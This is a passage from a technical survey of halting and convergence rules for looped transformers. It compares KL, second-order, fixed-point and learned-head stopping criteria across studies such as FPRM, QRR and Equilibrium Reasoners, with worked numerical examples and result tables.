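In Kohli and colleagues' transformers, which follow chains of facts, the KL rule alone often stopped computation too early, because the prediction sometimes changed little between iterations while its entropy was still high. They therefore required both a KL divergence below 0.01 and an entropy below 3. With both conditions, the number of iterations followed the number of hops more closely and overall results improved. The combined rule also worked reliably in all three training runs with sampled depths.

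Their entropy threshold is loose. In nats, an entropy of 3 corresponds to an even choice among about 20 of the 200 entities. The threshold prevents the network from stopping on an almost uniform prediction, but a prediction split between two wrong entities easily meets it.

The KL rule also fails when the output changes slowly. If the probability of the right answer rises from 10 to 90 per cent by two points per iteration, and the remaining probability is all on one wrong answer, the KL divergence never exceeds about 0.002. A threshold of 0.01 would stop the network after the first of those 40 iterations.

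### The second-order rule

*Two-Scale Latent Dynamics for Recurrent-Depth Transformers* (Pappone, Crisostomi and Rodolà, 2025) proposed the second-order rule after measuring how the state moves inside a loop. The researchers trained a 12-layer GPT-2-style language model and looped three groups of its middle layers separately. The state's steps shrank quickly, usually within five to ten iterations, and successive steps pointed in noticeably different directions, so the state followed a spiral.

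Loosening the second-order threshold from 0.00001 to 0.01 cut the time per token from about 580 to 360 milliseconds, with almost no effect on prediction quality. The KL rule also preserved quality but was slower because of the decoding. The state-change rule was fast, but quality began to fall at thresholds above 0.001 and dropped sharply at 0.01.

Pappone and colleagues explain that the second-order change becomes small once the spiral is steady. Geometry only partly supports this. If two successive steps have the same length $s$ and differ in direction by an angle $\varphi$, the second-order change is $2s\sin(\varphi/2)$, so in a steady spiral it shrinks only if the steps do. The angles they measured late in training were about 50 to 60 degrees, which makes the second-order change 0.84 to 1.0 times the step length. When the steps are shrinking, it is even larger relative to the latest step.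 The new rule may therefore preserve quality partly because the same threshold is about as strict for the second-order change as for the step length, or stricter, and because it must be met twice in a row.

The rule differs most from the state-change rule when the state moves in a straight line at constant speed, because the second-order change is then zero and the network stops. Stopping is useful if the answer has already settled, as it may have for the tokens whose states drift steadily in Geiping and colleagues' model, but it is too early if the state is still moving toward the answer. When the state alternates between two values, the second-order change is larger than the step. For example, a number that switches between 1.2 and 1.8 has a step of 0.6 and a second-order change of 1.2.

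### Choosing an iteration afterwards

Some methods run many iterations and then choose which one to use. Fan and colleagues train their addition networks with known step counts. At test time, they can either supply the count or use the iteration at which the network is most confident in its decoded answer. Finding the most confident iteration requires running to the iteration cap, so this option can improve accuracy but cannot save computation.

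Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Stop Overthinking at Test Time*, estimate when classification accuracy peaks without using test labels. They train a looped image network to classify small photographs and to identify which of four angles each one has been rotated by. At test time, they rotate the photographs by known angles, run the network for 100 iterations, and find the iteration at which it identifies the angles most accurately. They then use the same iteration for classification.

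On heavily corrupted photographs, their best network averaged 52.5 per cent at the estimated iteration and would have scored 52.9 per cent at the actual best iteration. A version with Adaptive Computation Time stopped after two iterations and scored 50.4 per cent. But the method doesn't adapt to individual photographs, because it chooses one iteration for a whole test set. Angle detection can also be a poor guide. On one noisy photograph of a cat, the network's confidence in the right class rose while it kept getting the angle wrong.

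Tran and colleagues also found a network whose state change shrank towards zero after about 20 iterations while its loss kept rising. The loss would have been constant if the state had stopped, so many tiny steps probably added up. When a state approaches its fixed point smoothly and each iteration multiplies the remaining distance by $r$, the step is $1-r$ times that distance. At $r = 0.99$, a step of 0.001 means the state is still about 0.1 away. If the state alternates around the fixed point instead, the step is $1+r$ times the distance. The same threshold on step size can therefore stop a smooth approach far too early and an alternating one only when it is very close.

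### Training a network to settle

Convergence is a better stopping signal when training prepares the network for it. Movahedi, Milovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Fixed-Point Reasoners*, train a network with 7 million parameters, the Fixed-Point Reasoning Model (FPRM), to solve puzzles. During training, the network iterates in short windows with a prediction loss after each one, and the run ends when the state settles. At test time the network stops when

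$$\frac{\lVert h_t - F(h_t) \rVert_\infty}{\lVert F(h_t) \rVert_\infty + \epsilon} < \tau,$$

where $F$ includes the input injection, $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and $\tau$ was 0.1 in their comparison with the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). The symbol $\lVert\cdot\rVert_\infty$ stands for the largest single entry, so one number that is still changing keeps the whole network running. An average could hide it. In a long addition where only one chain of carries is left, each iteration changes only a couple of columns out of perhaps a thousand.

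FPRM's state sometimes circles or alternates around a fixed point without reaching it. To prevent this, the network can take only part of each step:

$$h_{t+1} = \eta\, F(h_t) + (1-\eta)\, h_t.$$

Starting from 1.2, the update $F(h) = 3 - h$ alternates forever between 1.2 and 1.8, but damping it with $\eta = 0.5$ brings the state to the fixed point 1.5 in one step. Damping doesn't change the fixed points. FPRM lowers $\eta$ only when the state change has stopped shrinking for several iterations. Damping doesn't help if the state moves steadily away from the fixed point. For $F(h) = 1.1h$, the damped update still multiplies the state by $1 + 0.1\eta$ at each step.

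Movahedi and colleagues report that FPRM solves 94.2 per cent of the Sudoku-Extreme puzzles, although later groups got between 78 and 84 per cent when they retrained it. *Looped Actor* (2026) adapts FPRM for reinforcement learning, keeping the loop but stopping when the predicted distribution has stabilised.

### How long settling takes

If each iteration multiplies a disturbance by $r$, its size after $t$ iterations is $r^t$ times the original. The number of iterations needed to shrink it to a fraction $\delta$ is therefore about

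$$\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{-\log r}.$$

With $\delta = 0.001$, this gives about 66 iterations at $r = 0.9$ and 687 at $r = 0.99$. At $r = 1$ the disturbance never dies out.

Park and Rusch (2026) prove in *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* that one slow oscillation can impose this delay on the rest of the state. Near a solution, they split the state into an oscillating part that shrinks by a factor of $r$ per iteration and a remainder that would settle faster on its own. If the oscillation feeds into the remainder, the remainder settles at the slower rate. The formula then holds up to an additive constant as $\delta$ becomes small.

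They tested this on trained networks by removing the oscillating part once, near a solution, and letting the network continue as usual. FPRM settled sooner, by about the predicted number of iterations, and gave the same answer. But when they suppressed the oscillation before the answer had stabilised, accuracy fell. The oscillation can be part of the computation early on, so a designer can't just damp it from the start.

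Their own network, the Quotient Recurrent Reasoner (QRR), lets part of the state keep moving and ignores that motion when deciding whether to stop. Each token's state consists of pairs of numbers, which act as points on a plane. Rotating all of a token's points by the same angle doesn't affect the prediction, so the stopping rule rotates each token to give the closest match before comparing two successive states. For example, if a point circles the centre at a distance of 1.5, its coordinates never settle, but the rule treats it as settled because the distance stays the same.

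Park and Rusch compared the two networks on Sudoku-Extreme with a cap of 35,000 iterations:

| Network | Puzzles on which it stopped | Correct when it stopped | Median iterations | Middle half of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPRM | 100.0% | 91.1% | 122 | 39–295 |
| QRR | 98.0% | 99.9% | 27 | 23–63 |

QRR's share of wrong stops, 0.1 per cent, is near the low end of what trained heads achieve on these puzzles. Its median run took 1.9 seconds, compared with 5.4 for FPRM, even though each of its layers takes about 50 per cent longer. But on mazes with a single route, QRR took a median of 42 iterations, compared with 36 for FPRM, and both were right on about 98 per cent of the mazes where they stopped.

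Most of QRR's computation on Sudoku doesn't show up in its median iteration count. QRR runs to the iteration cap on 2 per cent of the puzzles, which alone adds 700 iterations to the average. It solves almost none of those puzzles, so a much lower cap would save most of this computation with little loss of accuracy.

A convergence rule can fail completely when the answer settles but the state does not. A weaker version of QRR, which ignored only rotations that turned every token by the same angle, solved 91.3 per cent of the puzzles but did not stop before the cap on any of them.

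### Settling at a wrong answer

In *Equilibrium Reasoners*, Huang, Geng and Kolter (2026) describe a network's states as settling into attractors, which may be fixed points or small cycles. Some attractors decode to the right answer and others to wrong ones. If a puzzle has both kinds, the starting state can determine which one the network reaches, and more iterations won't help once it has settled into a wrong one. Huang et al. train with random starting states and add a little noise at each iteration to make the right attractors easier to reach.

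Their network, trained with a cap of 16 iterations, solved 86.4 per cent of the Sudokus at that depth and 93.0 per cent with 64 iterations. Running each puzzle from 128 random starts and keeping the run that had converged most completely raised this to 99.8 per cent. On TRM, which lacked the new training, the same selection rule could do worse than a majority vote, because some runs converged firmly on wrong answers. Huang and colleagues therefore treat convergence as a signal of correctness that training has to make reliable.

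They also use a learned head rather than a convergence test to stop early. On a smaller Sudoku test with a cap of 1,024 iterations, the head cut the average to 58.7 iterations and lowered accuracy only from 96.1 to 95.3 per cent. A head trained with 16 iterations to recognise correct answers can thus stay useful far beyond that number, at least when the puzzles are no larger than those in training.

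A network can also become less accurate as it converges more reliably. Zela, Maranjyan and colleagues (2026), in *Spherical Fixed-Point Reasoners*, modified FPRM so that every token's state has length 1 and each iteration changes only its direction. Before each application of the block, the network moves the state part of the way towards the input. A Sudoku network learned to move it 47 per cent of the way, and they changed this fraction after training. Above 70 per cent, the network converged within a few iterations to the same state from every starting point, but that state no longer gave the correct solution. At 10 per cent, it didn't converge without damping.

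In ordinary use, the convergence test tends to stop this network late. On mazes, its accuracy levelled off within 20 to 35 iterations, but the state took 108 iterations on average to pass the test. FPRM took 130. Zela and colleagues used Anderson acceleration, a standard technique that predicts where the state is heading from past iterations. The network then stopped earlier on every maze, with accuracy within one percentage point. In their network, the settled state also differed between right and wrong answers. The vectors for the given digits ended about 65 degrees from their input vectors on unsolved Sudokus, compared with 52 degrees on solved ones. Checking this angle as well might catch wrong answers that pass the convergence test.

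### What these rules need from the block

Convergence rules don't add up stopping probabilities, so they avoid the limit that even small halting scores place on the length of a run. The best evidence that this helps on longer inputs comes from Movahedi and colleagues' test of combining permutations, which are reorderings of five objects. Networks trained on sequences of 32 permutations had to give the combined result of 128:

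| Network | Even permutations only | All permutations |
|---|---|---|
| FPRM, stops at convergence | 98.1% | 98.8% |
| TRM with added convolution, fixed iterations | 91.4% | 97.2% |
| TRM with added convolution, learned head | 65.3% | 96.2% |

FPRM's computation grew smoothly with sequence length. On the first task, the learned head also used more iterations on longer sequences, but it lowered accuracy by 26 points. On the second, only a few training runs produced a head that adapted, and the others used the full budget. FPRM and TRM differ in their blocks as well as their stopping rules, so the first row alone doesn't isolate the benefit of convergence. The drop from the second row to the third is clearer evidence that the head stopped some runs at the wrong time.

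A long run still gives a convergence rule more chances to stop by mistake. If an unfinished state looked settled in 1 per cent of iterations, independently each time, a network that needed 200 iterations would stop early 87 per cent of the time. Requiring two such iterations in a row would reduce this to about 2 per cent. In practice, an unfinished state can look settled for longer than that, so QRR waits until its test has held for a set number of iterations.

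A head trained on correctness runs unsolved puzzles to the iteration cap. A convergence rule can stop on them earlier, and if the state has reached a true fixed point, this loses nothing because further iterations would give the same answer. The error then comes from the block, not the stopping rule. However, stopping no longer indicates that the answer is right, as FPRM's 8.9 per cent of wrong stops on Sudoku show.

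Some computations never settle into a stable state. In Shapiro's token-passing task, the state keeps changing, and a confidence rule could stop after the first pass because every pass gives a complete answer.

It is also unclear how far the puzzle results apply to language. Movahedi and colleagues tested only algorithmic tasks, and in Geiping and colleagues' language model, the states of some tokens keep circling or drifting and never settle. A rule based on the prediction can still stop on those tokens, but a stable prediction is weaker evidence than a stable state that the computation has finished.
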